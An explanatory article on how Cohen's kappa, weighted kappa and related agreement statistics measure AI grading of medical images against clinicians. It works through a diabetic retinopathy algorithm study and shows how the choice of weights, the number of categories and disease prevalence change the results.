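# Kappa and correlation as measures of AI against clinician grading of medical images

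## What is being compared when an AI and clinicians grade the same images?

Grading a medical image means assigning it to a category that describes how severe a disease looks. Eye doctors grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and pathologists grade slides of liver tissue for scarring. Computer programs can also grade images. Most are neural networks, which learn from large collections of images that people have already graded. The word "grader" (or "reader") covers both people and programs. To validate a program, researchers usually have it and clinicians grade the same images, then calculate how closely the two sets of grades match. They tend to report the match as a single number, commonly Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two graders' category frequencies would produce by chance, or Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of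 scores follow a straight line.

A high score is evidence that the program is nearly always right only if the clinicians' grades are nearly always right. If clinicians often miss the disease, a program can match them closely by missing it as well.

### Ordered grades

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, worsens gradually and causes few symptoms until it is advanced. A label of "diseased" or "healthy" would leave out most of what a doctor needs to know. Clinical trials use a detailed scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). According to *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a grader rates 21 kinds of lesion in each photographic field, and a computer program then assigns one of 14 levels. Few doctors outside research use this scale. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) reports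 that an international workshop therefore agreed in 2002 on a simpler scale for everyday practice, with levels that reflect the risk that the disease will become more severe. This scale, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, has five grades.

*The United Kingdom Diabetic Retinopathy Electronic Medical Record Users Group* (Lee et al., 2017) measured that risk using the records of 50,254 eyes at 19 UK hospital eye services. The table pairs its five-year figures, as reported in the review *Role of Oral Antioxidant Supplementation in the Current Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, with the visible signs listed for each grade in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023).

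| Grade | Main visible signs | Risk of proliferative disease within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal retina | 2.2% |
| Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in capillary walls) only | 13% |
| Moderate | Small haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, without signs of severe disease | 27.2% |
| Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one | 45.5% |
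| Proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Already present |

Patients in primary care show a similar gradient. *Progression of diabetic retinopathy in a longitudinal real-world study* (Lalwani, Wykoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a US database of about 42,000 eyes, 9.6% of all eyes worsened by two or more steps on the ETDRS scale within five years, compared with about 36% of the eyes that started with moderate to severe disease.

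A scale of this kind is ordinal, meaning that its categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. Researchers often number the grades 0 to 4, but Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, point out that these numbers are only labels. Severe retinopathy (3) is not three times as bad as mild retinopathy (1). In Yang and colleagues' comparison of scales, the grades also differ in breadth, with "moderate" covering three levels of the ETDRS scale and "mild" and "severe" covering one each. Any statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones has to assume a size for each step.

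### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

To identify a grader's errors, researchers need a reference standard, meaning a set of grades they treat as correct. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The agency acknowledges that medical opinion and practice determine which method qualifies, that some conditions have no agreed standard, and that some standards are known to be wrong for a noticeable share of patients. For graded images, the reference standard is usually another set of human grades, often from more experienced specialists.

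A study that compares an AI with clinicians may test whether the AI agrees with them, whether either grades consistently, or whether the grades are correct. Vanbelle and colleagues found that studies of fetal heart monitoring used "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the two are separate concepts with separate statistics. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical. Reliability is how well a measurement distinguishes between patients, and researchers calculate it as the variation between patients divided by the total variation in the measurements. They estimate it from repeated gradings by one grader on different occasions or by several graders independently.

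Agreement alone reveals little about why two graders differ or which one is right. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological, and they agreed on 23 of them, or 69.7%. In all ten disagreements, the second expert chose the more serious category, by one step. Perhaps each expert was perfectly consistent but they used different thresholds. Having the same experts grade the recordings again could test this, but showing whose threshold was right would require knowing what happened to the babies.

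Accuracy is how close the grades are to the patient's true condition. The FDA uses "diagnostic accuracy" to mean agreement with the reference standard, which is the same thing only when the reference standard is right. The agency also warns that two tests "could agree and both be wrong". In its example of 220 hypothetical patients, a new test and an older one give the same result for 211, but comparison with a reference standard shows that both are wrong for seven of those. Someone who saw only the two tests' results could not identify the seven.

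Shared mistakes are much more common when the image does not show the disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination. If two readers both miss a lesion that the X-ray does not show, they agree about that tooth, and an AI trained on their readings will probably agree with them. Of the 44 AI studies in the review, 34 either took their reference standard from a human reading of the same image or left its origin unclear. One commercial family of AI products detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional scan that specialists read without seeing the AI's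 results. These figures come from two studies with different patients and designs, so the change of reference may explain only part of the gap.

Retinal photographs can also miss lesions. Yang and colleagues note that even the seven standard fields of the research protocol cover only about 30% of the retina. Neither a clinician nor an AI grading a photograph can see a lesion outside the frame.

### One set of photographs, seven graders

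In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017; published in *Ophthalmology* in 2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had six eye doctors and an algorithm grade the same retinal photographs on the five-grade scale. The paper is a useful worked example because one table shows all of the algorithm's grades against the reference standard, so readers can recalculate the algorithm's kappa, sensitivity and specificity. The algorithm is about nine years old, so the paper is not evidence of what AI can do now.

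Clinics affiliated with EyePACS, a telemedicine network for retinopathy screening, took the photographs between May and October 2015. The researchers began with 1,958 images from just under 1,000 people and set aside 145 that were not fully gradable, leaving 1,813. The results therefore cover reasonably clear photographs, and the counts refer to images rather than patients.

Three retina specialists, ophthalmologists with further training in diseases of the retina, first graded every image independently. They then discussed each image on which they had disagreed until they settled on one grade, a process called adjudication. The resulting grades served as the reference standard. They did not discuss images on which all three had initially agreed, so an error they all shared would have remained in the reference standard. Three other ophthalmologists graded the images separately.

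The algorithm was a neural network that calculated a probability for each grade. It compared these probabilities with thresholds, starting with proliferative disease and working down to mild, and assigned the first grade whose probability passed its threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds so that the algorithm would miss few diseased eyes, although this meant more false alarms.

A confusion matrix counts how often each pair of grades occurred. In the one for the algorithm, each row is a reference grade and each column a grade from the algorithm:

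| Reference grade | AI: none | AI: mild | AI: moderate | AI: severe | AI: proliferative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | **1,356** | 74 | 44 | 1 | 3 | 1,478 |
| Mild | 7 | **43** | 74 | 0 | 1 | 125 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 | **98** | 36 | 4 | 144 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | **47** | 1 | 50 |
| Proliferative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **12** | 16 |
| Total | 1,366 | 120 | 218 | 88 | 21 | 1,813 |

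The first row covers the 1,478 images in which the specialists found no retinopathy. The algorithm gave 1,356 of them the same grade, rated 74 mild and 44 moderate, and placed four in the two highest grades. The exact matches, in bold on the diagonal, add up to 1,556 of 1,813 images, so the percent agreement is 85.8%.

The algorithm and the specialists disagreed on the other 257 images. The algorithm graded 238 of these higher than the specialists did (right of the diagonal) and 19 lower (left of it). Most of the disagreements, 201, were by one grade. The other 56 were by two grades or more, and the algorithm gave the higher grade in 53 of them. Krause and colleagues attribute this pattern to the cautious thresholds. A percentage alone would not show the pattern, and many studies publish too little to check for one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review,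 had to reconstruct confusion matrices from other reported figures, and many studies did not supply enough for that.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Screening programmes often need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to refer a patient to a specialist. A cut-off reduces the five-grade table to two categories. If the cut-off is "moderate or worse", 144 + 50 + 16 = 210 images are diseased according to the reference standard, and the other 1,603 are not.

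Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a grader classifies as diseased. The algorithm placed 204 of the 210 images at moderate or above, so its sensitivity was 97.1%. It graded three of the other six as mild and three as free of retinopathy. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that a grader classifies correctly. The algorithm did so for 1,480 of 1,603, so its specificity was 92.3%. The other 123 were false positives by the specialists' grades. They made up more than a third of the 327 images that the algorithm placed at moderate or above, despite its high specificity.

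The cut-off also discards detail. The 36 images that the specialists graded moderate and the algorithm graded severe count as errors in the five-grade table but as correct here, because both grades fall on the same side of the cut-off.

Both shares are only as reliable as the adjudicated grades used to calculate them. When the comparison is with something other than a reference standard, the FDA asks manufacturers to calculate the same shares but call them "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". A reader who doubts the specialists' grades can treat the 97.1% as positive percent agreement, the share of the specialists' positive cases that the algorithm also called positive.

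### When most images are normal

Percent agreement is the easiest of these figures to understand, and organisations use it to check people as well as programs. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016) explains that the English eye screening programme gives each human grader an agreement rate. A grader who matches the final grade on 80 of 100 images scores 80%. The rate depends heavily on which images are included. When a first-line grader judges images free of disease, no one else grades 90% of them. The grader's own answer is then the final grade, so the programme leaves those images out of the calculation.

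In the retinal study, the specialists found no retinopathy in 81.5% of the photographs. A program that answered "none" every time would therefore reach 81.5% agreement, only about four percentage points below the algorithm. On the yes-or-no question, it would reach 88.4% agreement while missing all 210 cases of moderate or worse disease.

The algorithm's 85.8% agreement also mostly reflects its results on healthy eyes. It matched the reference grade on 91.7% of the images without retinopathy but on only 200 of the 335 (59.7%) with some retinopathy. It matched on 43 of the 125 mild cases, about a third, and graded more of them moderate than mild. Mild cases make up 7% of the sample, so this weakness has little effect on the overall figure.

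The FDA gives an invented example of the same effect with two outcomes. A new test and an older one agree on 552 of 572 patients (96.5%), but the new test is positive for only 40 of the 59 patients who test positive on the older one. The agency therefore discourages manufacturers from describing a test by overall agreement alone or by Cohen's kappa alone, even though kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

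## How is Cohen's kappa calculated, and what do its weights change?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales*. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of images on which the two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance. The bottom is the largest value the top could take, because pₒ cannot exceed 1.

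### Counting agreement beyond chance

In the retinal study, the algorithm and the specialists agreed on 1,556 of 1,813 images, so pₒ is 0.858. To calculate pₑ, Cohen imagined two graders who work independently but use each grade as often as the real graders did. The specialists chose "none" for 81.5% of the images, and the algorithm chose it for 75.3%. If they chose independently, both would choose "none" for 0.815 × 0.753 = 61.4% of the images, or about 1,114. The same multiplication gives the expected matches for the other grades.

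| Grade | Specialists' total | AI's total | Matches expected by chance | Matches observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,478 | 1,366 | 1,113.6 | 1,356 |
| Mild | 125 | 120 | 8.3 | 43 |
| Moderate | 144 | 218 | 17.3 | 98 |
| Severe | 50 | 88 | 2.4 | 47 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 21 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Total | 1,813 | 1,813 | 1,141.8 | 1,556 |

Chance would therefore produce 1,141.8 matches, so pₑ is 1,141.8 / 1,813 = 0.630. The algorithm had 1,556 matches, which is 414.2 more than chance would produce. Perfect agreement would have given 1,813 matches, which is 671.2 more than chance. Kappa is the first difference divided by the second, 414.2 / 671.2 = 0.617.

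Counting disagreements gives the same kappa. Chance would produce 671.2 disagreements and the study found 257, which is 38.3% as many, so kappa is 1 − 0.383 = 0.617. Kappa is 1 when the graders never disagree and 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts. It is negative when they disagree more often than that, and it cannot fall below −1.

The program that answers "none" every time has a kappa of exactly 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 81.5%. A teaching page from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* has a similar example with 100 cases. Observers A and B each call 20 cases positive, but only 10 of those are the same cases, while observer C calls every case negative. B and C each agree with A on 80 cases, but kappa is 0.375 for B and 0 for C.

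Kappa calculated from a sample of images is an estimate. The York page gives a formula for its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as √[pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n] / (1 − pₑ), where n is the number of cases. For the retinal table, the standard error is 0.022 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.66. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula treats the images as independent. The 1,813 photographs came from fewer than 1,000 people, and two photographs of one person tend to resemble each other.

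### What "chance" means

The calculation of pₑ assumes that graders assign grades at random, in the same proportions as the real graders, without looking at the images. Critics of kappa object that no clinician works like this. An ophthalmologist who sees a clear retina and writes "none" is not guessing. When ophthalmologists are unsure, they usually hesitate between two neighbouring grades rather than among all five. Krause and colleagues found that the specialists often disagreed about whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. If the eye has no other lesions, this distinction determines whether the grade is mild or moderate.

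The objection matters for the retinal table because healthy eyes account for 1,113.6 of the 1,141.8 expected matches. Kappa in effect subtracts that many correct "none" grades as chance agreement, although the algorithm probably reached nearly all of them by finding no lesions. The graders also chose "none" often because most of the patients had no retinopathy, not out of habit.

Vanbelle (2016), in *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients*, accepts that the chance correction makes kappa depend on how often each grader uses each category, but defends the correction with an invented example. Two pairs of raters each sort 120 items into three categories, and each pair agrees on 84 items, or 70%. The first pair uses the categories equally often and agrees on 28 items in each. The second pair puts most items in category 1 and agrees only on items in that category. Kappa is 0.55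 for the first pair and 0.12 for the second, even though their percent agreement is the same.

The term pₑ is a poor estimate of how many matches were lucky guesses. It works better as a baseline, since it is the agreement that a grader with the right category frequencies could expect without examining anyone.

### Weighting disagreements by their size

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. If the specialists grade an eye as healthy, the algorithm loses as much for "mild" as for "proliferative". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, addressed this by giving each kind of disagreement its own penalty, or weight:

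weighted κ = 1 − (total penalty observed) / (total penalty expected by chance)

If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the result is ordinary kappa. Cohen's formula allows any weights, but researchers mostly use one of two sets. Linear weights, which Cicchetti and Allison proposed in 1971 for scoring sleep recordings, grow with the number of steps between the two grades. Quadratic weights, from Fleiss and Cohen in 1973, grow with the square of that number. Textbooks often divide the weights by the largest one so that they run from 0 to 1. This does not affect kappa, because it shrinks the observed and expected penalties by the same factor.

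Both calculations use the number of disagreements of each size expected by chance. For example, by chance the specialists would choose "none" and the algorithm "mild" for 1,478 × 120 / 1,813 = 97.8 images. Adding the expected counts for all pairs of grades one step apart gives 230.9 images.

| Steps apart | Images observed | Images expected by chance | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
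| 1 | 201 | 230.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 51 | 299.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 111.9 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 29.2 | 4 | 16 |

With linear weights, the observed penalty is 201 × 1 + 51 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 321. The expected penalty, calculated in the same way, is 1,281.8. Kappa is 1 − 321 / 1,281.8 = 0.750.

With quadratic weights, the observed penalty is 201 × 1 + 51 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 16 = 471, and the expected penalty is about 2,902. Kappa is 1 − 471 / 2,902 = 0.838. Krause and colleagues used quadratic weights and reported 0.84.

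The same 1,813 pairs of grades therefore give a kappa of 0.62, 0.75 or 0.84, depending on the weights. The table of distances shows that the algorithm made almost as many one-step errors as chance would produce (201 against 230.9), but only about a sixth as many two-step errors and very few larger ones. Heavier weights on large errors raise kappa here because they reduce the share of the expected penalty that comes from one-step errors, the algorithm's weakest area. That share is 34% in ordinary kappa, 18% with linear weights and 8% with quadratic weights.

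Quadratic kappa is higher than linear kappa for most graders of ordered scales, because people and programs confuse neighbouring grades far more often than distant ones. Vanbelle notes that the reverse is rare in practice. A higher quadratic kappa is therefore expected from almost any competent grader and does not indicate especially good grading.

Vanbelle recommends a simple interpretation of linear kappa, as a comparison of the average distance between the two graders with the average distance expected by chance. The algorithm differed from the specialists by an average of 0.18 grades, about a quarter of the 0.71 expected by chance.

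Linear kappa is also a weighted average of the kappas at each possible yes-or-no cut-off. For the algorithm these are 0.79 for "mild or worse", 0.72 for "moderate or worse", 0.72 for "severe or worse" and 0.65 for "proliferative". The weighted average is 0.75 because the first two cut-offs have 84% of the weight. Few eyes in the sample had severe or proliferative disease, so the algorithm's results on the most dangerous cases have little influence on the average.

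Quadratic kappa is harder to explain, but in large samples it nearly equals the intraclass correlation coefficient, a standard measure of reliability. Vanbelle attributes quadratic kappa's popularity to this similarity. It is also identical to the concordance correlation coefficient calculated on numbered grades.

### Choosing the weights

The argument for quadratic weights is that large errors do more harm. A patient with proliferative disease will still see a specialist soon if a grader calls it severe, but may go home and lose sight if the grader calls it "none". A statistic that counts the second error the same as the first, or only four times as much, may give dangerous graders too high a score. With quadratic weights, the three healthy eyes that the algorithm graded as proliferative count as much as 48 one-step errors.

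Weighting disagreements by the number of steps between grades can also hide the errors that matter most, because the consequences of a step depend on where it falls. If a screening programme refers patients with moderate or worse disease, a step from mild to moderate decides whether the patient sees a specialist, while a step from none to mild does not. The algorithm put 129 images on the wrong side of that cut-off, 77 of them by a single step. Quadratic weights give each of those 77 errors the smallest penalty, one sixteenth of the maximum, which is the same as for each of the 81 disagreements between none and mild that would not change the referral.

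Researchers can handle this with Cohen's formula by choosing weights that suit the decision. If the penalty is 1 for any pair of grades on opposite sides of the referral cut-off and 0 for all other pairs, the algorithm's kappa is 0.72, the same as the ordinary kappa of the two-category table. It measures agreement about referral, but not about whether a referred patient has moderate or proliferative disease, which may decide how urgent the appointment is.

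The choice of weights can change which of two pairs of graders looks better. In an example from Cohen's 1968 paper, two psychiatrists sorted patients into three diagnoses of increasing seriousness. Vanbelle compared them with two invented pairs of raters who had the same category frequencies.

| Raters | Same category | One step apart | Two steps apart | Ordinary kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
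|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohen's psychiatrists | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Invented pair B | 61% | 38% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Invented pair C | 49% | 48% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The psychiatrists agree better than pair B by ordinary kappa, equally well by linear kappa and worse by quadratic kappa. They matched exactly more often than pair B but had ten times as many two-step disagreements. Pair C has the same quadratic kappa as the psychiatrists even though it agreed on fewer than half of the patients. A formula can't determine whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones, because that depends on what happens to the patients.

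Researchers who choose the weights after seeing the data can choose those that give the most flattering result. Vanbelle discourages reporting whichever kappa is highest and advises giving both weighted versions, or the linear one if there is room for only one. The York page advises fixing the weights in advance and stating them. It adds that Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set them, but that most people probably accept their software's default. For a screening tool, linear kappa together with the results at the referral cut-off would be more informative than quadratic kappa alone.

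### More than two graders

Cohen's kappa compares two graders, but validation studies often have three or more. Fleiss' kappa, which the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, starts with the share of grader pairs that agree on each image. If two specialists choose "moderate" and a third chooses "mild", one of the three pairs agrees, so the image scores one third. The average score over all images is pₒ. To find pₑ, Fleiss pooled the grades from all graders, squared each grade's share of the total and added the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

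In an example on the York page, ten analysts watched recordings of family discussions and classified 40 statements as those of an "adult", a "parent" or a "child". Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. The method pools the grades, so different people can grade different images, as long as each image has the same number of grades. Pooling also hides whether one grader is stricter than the rest. The original Fleiss' kappa has no weights, so it treats all disagreements on an ordered scale as equally serious.

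Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for studies of texts and media, also pools the grades. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works for any number of graders and when some grades are missing. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between grades. If they number the grades 0 to 4 and square the differences, alpha for the retinal table is 0.84, almost the same as quadratic kappa.

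Alpha also has an "ordinal" setting, in which the distance between two grades depends on how many of the assigned grades lie between them. Because so many of the retinal images were healthy, this setting makes the step from none to mild nearly 18 times as long as the step from severe to proliferative, and alpha is 0.81. The setting avoids assuming equal steps, but it bases their lengths on how common each grade is rather than on medical importance.

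### Comparing kappas from different studies

Two kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights. Krause and colleagues also published a confusion matrix for the majority grade of the three ophthalmologists, which covers 1,810 of the images. The same formulas give the following results for this matrix.

| Compared with the specialists' adjudicated grades | Ordinary kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
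|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithm | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With any one set of weights, the ophthalmologists' majority scores slightly higher than the algorithm. But if one paper reported the algorithm's quadratic kappa (0.84) and another reported the ophthalmologists' linear kappa (0.78), a reader might conclude that the algorithm was better. There was a mix-up over the weights even in the regulatory validation of an AI tool that helps to grade liver biopsies.

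The quadratic penalty for a one-step error depends on the number of grades, too. It is one sixteenth of the maximum with five grades and a quarter with three, and with two grades every error has the maximum penalty. Merging neighbouring grades also turns some disagreements into matches. The table shows the combined effect on the algorithm's results.

| Scale | Ordinary kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
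|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five grades | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Three grades: none or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Two grades: below moderate, moderate or worse | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

As the scale is reduced to fewer categories, ordinary kappa rises and quadratic kappa falls, even though the algorithm and the images are the same. Linear kappa changes least. *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) examined this effect, and Vanbelle cites the paper as a reason to prefer linear weights.

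Merging categories can change ordinary kappa substantially. In an example on the York page, family doctors and health visitors rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent, with a kappa of 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised kappa to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raised it to 0.31. With all four categories, linear weights gave 0.23 and quadratic weights 0.35.

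Many papers describe kappa values in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. In the York page's version, 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" agreement and anything higher is "very good". By these bands, the algorithm's agreement with the specialists is good with linear weights and very good with quadratic weights. The bands are the same whatever the weights or the number of grades, and according to the York page, they are little help in judging whether an assessment is good enough for clinical use.

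The same problem affects comparisons with older research. Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies of retinopathy grading in their introduction, with kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders, but do not give the weights. If those studies used ordinary kappa, the algorithm's comparable figure is 0.62, which falls inside their range. Using its 0.84 instead would make the algorithm look like a large improvement.

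## Why can the same grader earn a different kappa in different groups of patients?

Kappa depends on the patients as well as the graders, so two studies can use the same weights and the same number of grades and still produce kappas that are not comparable. Much of the difference comes from prevalence, the share of patients or images in the sample that have the condition. For example, in the yes-or-no version of the retinal table, with "moderate or worse" as the cut-off, the specialists graded 11.6% of the images as diseased. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 97.1%, a specificity of 92.3% and a kappa of 0.72.

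### The same error rates at different prevalences

Suppose a clinic runs the algorithm on 10,000 images, of which only 2% show moderate or worse disease, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Reference grade | AI: moderate or worse | AI: below moderate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate or worse | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| Below moderate | 752 | 9,048 | 9,800 |
| Total | 946 | 9,054 | 10,000 |

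The algorithm matches the reference standard on 194 + 9,048 = 9,242 images. By chance, both grades would be "moderate or worse" for 200 × 946 / 10,000 = 18.9 images and "below moderate" for 9,800 × 9,054 / 10,000 = 8,872.9, a total of 8,891.8 expected matches. Kappa is (9,242 − 8,891.8) / (10,000 − 8,891.8) = 350.2 / 1,108.2 = 0.32.

The same calculation at other prevalences gives the following results.

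| Diseased images | Percent agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Share of flagged images that are diseased |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 0.89 | 92.7% |
| 30% | 93.8% | 56.2% | 0.86 | 84.4% |
| 11.6% | 92.9% | 74.6% | 0.72 | 62.4% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 84.1% | 0.53 | 40.0% |
| 2% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 0.32 | 20.5% |
| 1% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 0.19 | 11.3% |

As prevalence falls, percent agreement hardly changes, but the agreement expected by chance rises steeply. At a prevalence of 50%, chance would produce 5,000 disagreements in 10,000 images, and the algorithm has 527, about a tenth as many. At 2%, chance would produce only 1,108, and the algorithm has 758, more than two thirds as many. When disease is rare, kappa is low and most of the images that the algorithm flags are false alarms, as the last column shows.

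*Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) models two readers who both make mistakes. With 95% sensitivity and specificity for each reader and a prevalence of 1%, their kappa is only 0.14. In this model, raising both readers' sensitivity to 99% increases kappa only to 0.16. Doubling the prevalence instead, with no change in the readers' skill, increases it to 0.25, and raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to 0.46. For a rare disease, kappa is therefore a poor measure of how many sick patients the readers miss.

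These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but both may vary between real groups of patients. In the retinal study, the algorithm wrongly flagged 48 of the 1,478 images without retinopathy (3.2%) but 75 of the 125 with mild retinopathy (60%), so its specificity depends on what share of the patients below the cut-off have mild disease. If mild disease were rarer in the clinic by the same factor as more serious disease, specificity would be 96.1% and kappa would be 0.48 instead of 0.32.

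Changing the mix of patients can lower kappa even when the change in prevalence alone would raise it. Suppose researchers kept every image with any retinopathy but only one in ten of those without. The prevalence of moderate or worse disease would rise from 11.6% to 43.5%, but kappa would fall to 0.65, because mild cases would make up almost half of the images below the cut-off and specificity would drop to 70.7%. If error rates had stayed constant, kappa would have risen to 0.89.

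### High agreement with low kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two results they called paradoxes, one of which is that two graders can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives an example adapted from a study in which rheumatologists compared pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and decided whether joint damage had progressed. The counts in the example are invented to resemble the study's results.

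| What the two rheumatologists knew | Both saw progression | Neither saw it | They disagreed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The order of the X-rays | 33 | 5 | 8 | 82.6% | 0.45 |
| Not the order | 13 | 25 | 8 | 82.6% | 0.63 |

The patients were the same both times, so the true amount of progression could not have changed. The rheumatologists reported progression in 80% of patients when they knew the order and in 37% when they did not. Kappa can therefore change with the graders' thresholds, even in the same patients.

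A more extreme case comes from *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla for testing AI models. Two raters checked the entries, and each approved 95.0% of them. They agreed on 90.4%, yet kappa was −0.011. The percentages imply that both raters rejected only about 0.2% of the entries, and two people who each rejected 5% at random would overlap about as often (0.25%). Kappa was rightly low, because one rater's rejection did not help predict the other's. The project kept only entries that both had approved.

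### Higher kappa when graders' frequencies differ

The other paradox concerns graders who use the categories at different rates, which statisticians call bias. For example, two pairs of graders each examine 100 X-rays for fractures. In both pairs, the graders agree on 20 fractures and 50 normal images and disagree on the other 30 images. In the first pair, the disagreements are evenly split, so each grader reports 35 fractures. In the second, one grader reports fractures in all 30 disputed images, making 50 in total, while the other reports only 20. Kappa is 0.34 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second.

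Graders who report fractures at different rates are expected to agree less often by chance, so the same 70% agreement gives a higher kappa. Warrens (2010), in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*, proved that this holds generally when observed agreement is fixed. Rewarding graders for having different thresholds seems perverse, but it is partly defensible here because the other grader also reported every fracture that the stricter one did, and moving one threshold might remove most of the disagreements.

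When one grader flags more images than the other, the effect on kappa is often small. The retinal algorithm flagged 327 images and the specialists flagged 210. If the 129 disagreements had been split evenly between images flagged only by the algorithm and images flagged only by the specialists, kappa would have been 0.718 instead of 0.720.

### Enriched test sets

Researchers often enrich a test set with more diseased cases than a clinic would see. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 20 diseased ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well. But a kappa measured on the enriched set applies only to that mixture of cases.

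Erdmann and colleagues use a study of chest examinations, in which four physicians each examined 24 patients, to show how much prevalence can change kappa. Kappa was 0.50 for one sign, an unusually resonant sound when the doctor taps the chest. That value is consistent with a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 93% and a prevalence of 10%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be 0.10 among the patients for whom doctors would use the examination if only 1% of them had the sign.

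*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a small language model trained to decide which research abstracts belonged in a literature review. On a test set of 56 abstracts, 30.4% of them relevant, kappa between the model's decisions and a human's was 0.875. On the full collection of 8,277 abstracts, only 34 of them relevant, it was 0.045. Part of the drop came from lower sensitivity, which fell from 94.1% to 91.2%, and lower specificity, which fell from 94.9% to 86.4%. But even if both had stayed at their test-set values, the lower prevalence would have reduced kappa to about 0.12.

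Some statisticians recommend balanced samples, in which every category is equally common. Erdmann and colleagues disagree and say the sample must be drawn at random from the population in which doctors will use the test. They are right if kappa is the main result. An enriched sample is still useful for estimating sensitivity and specificity, provided that its healthy and diseased cases resemble those in the clinic. Researchers can then use those estimates to calculate the kappa to expect at the clinic's prevalence.

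In random samples, kappa is very imprecise when a condition is rare. If two graders examine 100 images and both flag only the same one, kappa is 1. If one of them also flags a second image, kappa drops to 0.66. Erdmann and colleagues also discuss a study in which four endoscopists assessed recordings from 51 patients and had a kappa of 0.36 for one finding. If the prevalence was 5%, the true kappa could plausibly have been between 0.09 and 0.79.

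Comparing published kappas can therefore favour the worse system. A program with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity would outperform the retinal algorithm on both measures, but in a sample with 5% prevalence its kappa would be 0.65, lower than the 0.72 that the algorithm achieved at 11.6% prevalence.

### Relative and absolute measures

De Vet and colleagues argue that kappa measures something clinicians seldom ask about. They give the example of a weighing scale. An error of half a kilogram matters little for adults, who weigh from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg, but makes the scale useless for newborns, who weigh between 1.5 and 5 kg. The error in kilograms is an absolute measure. Reliability is relative to how much the weights vary, so the same error makes it lower for newborns. Kappa and correlation are also relative measures, so they depend on how much the patients vary. If a condition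 is graded only as present or absent, patients vary most when half of them have it.

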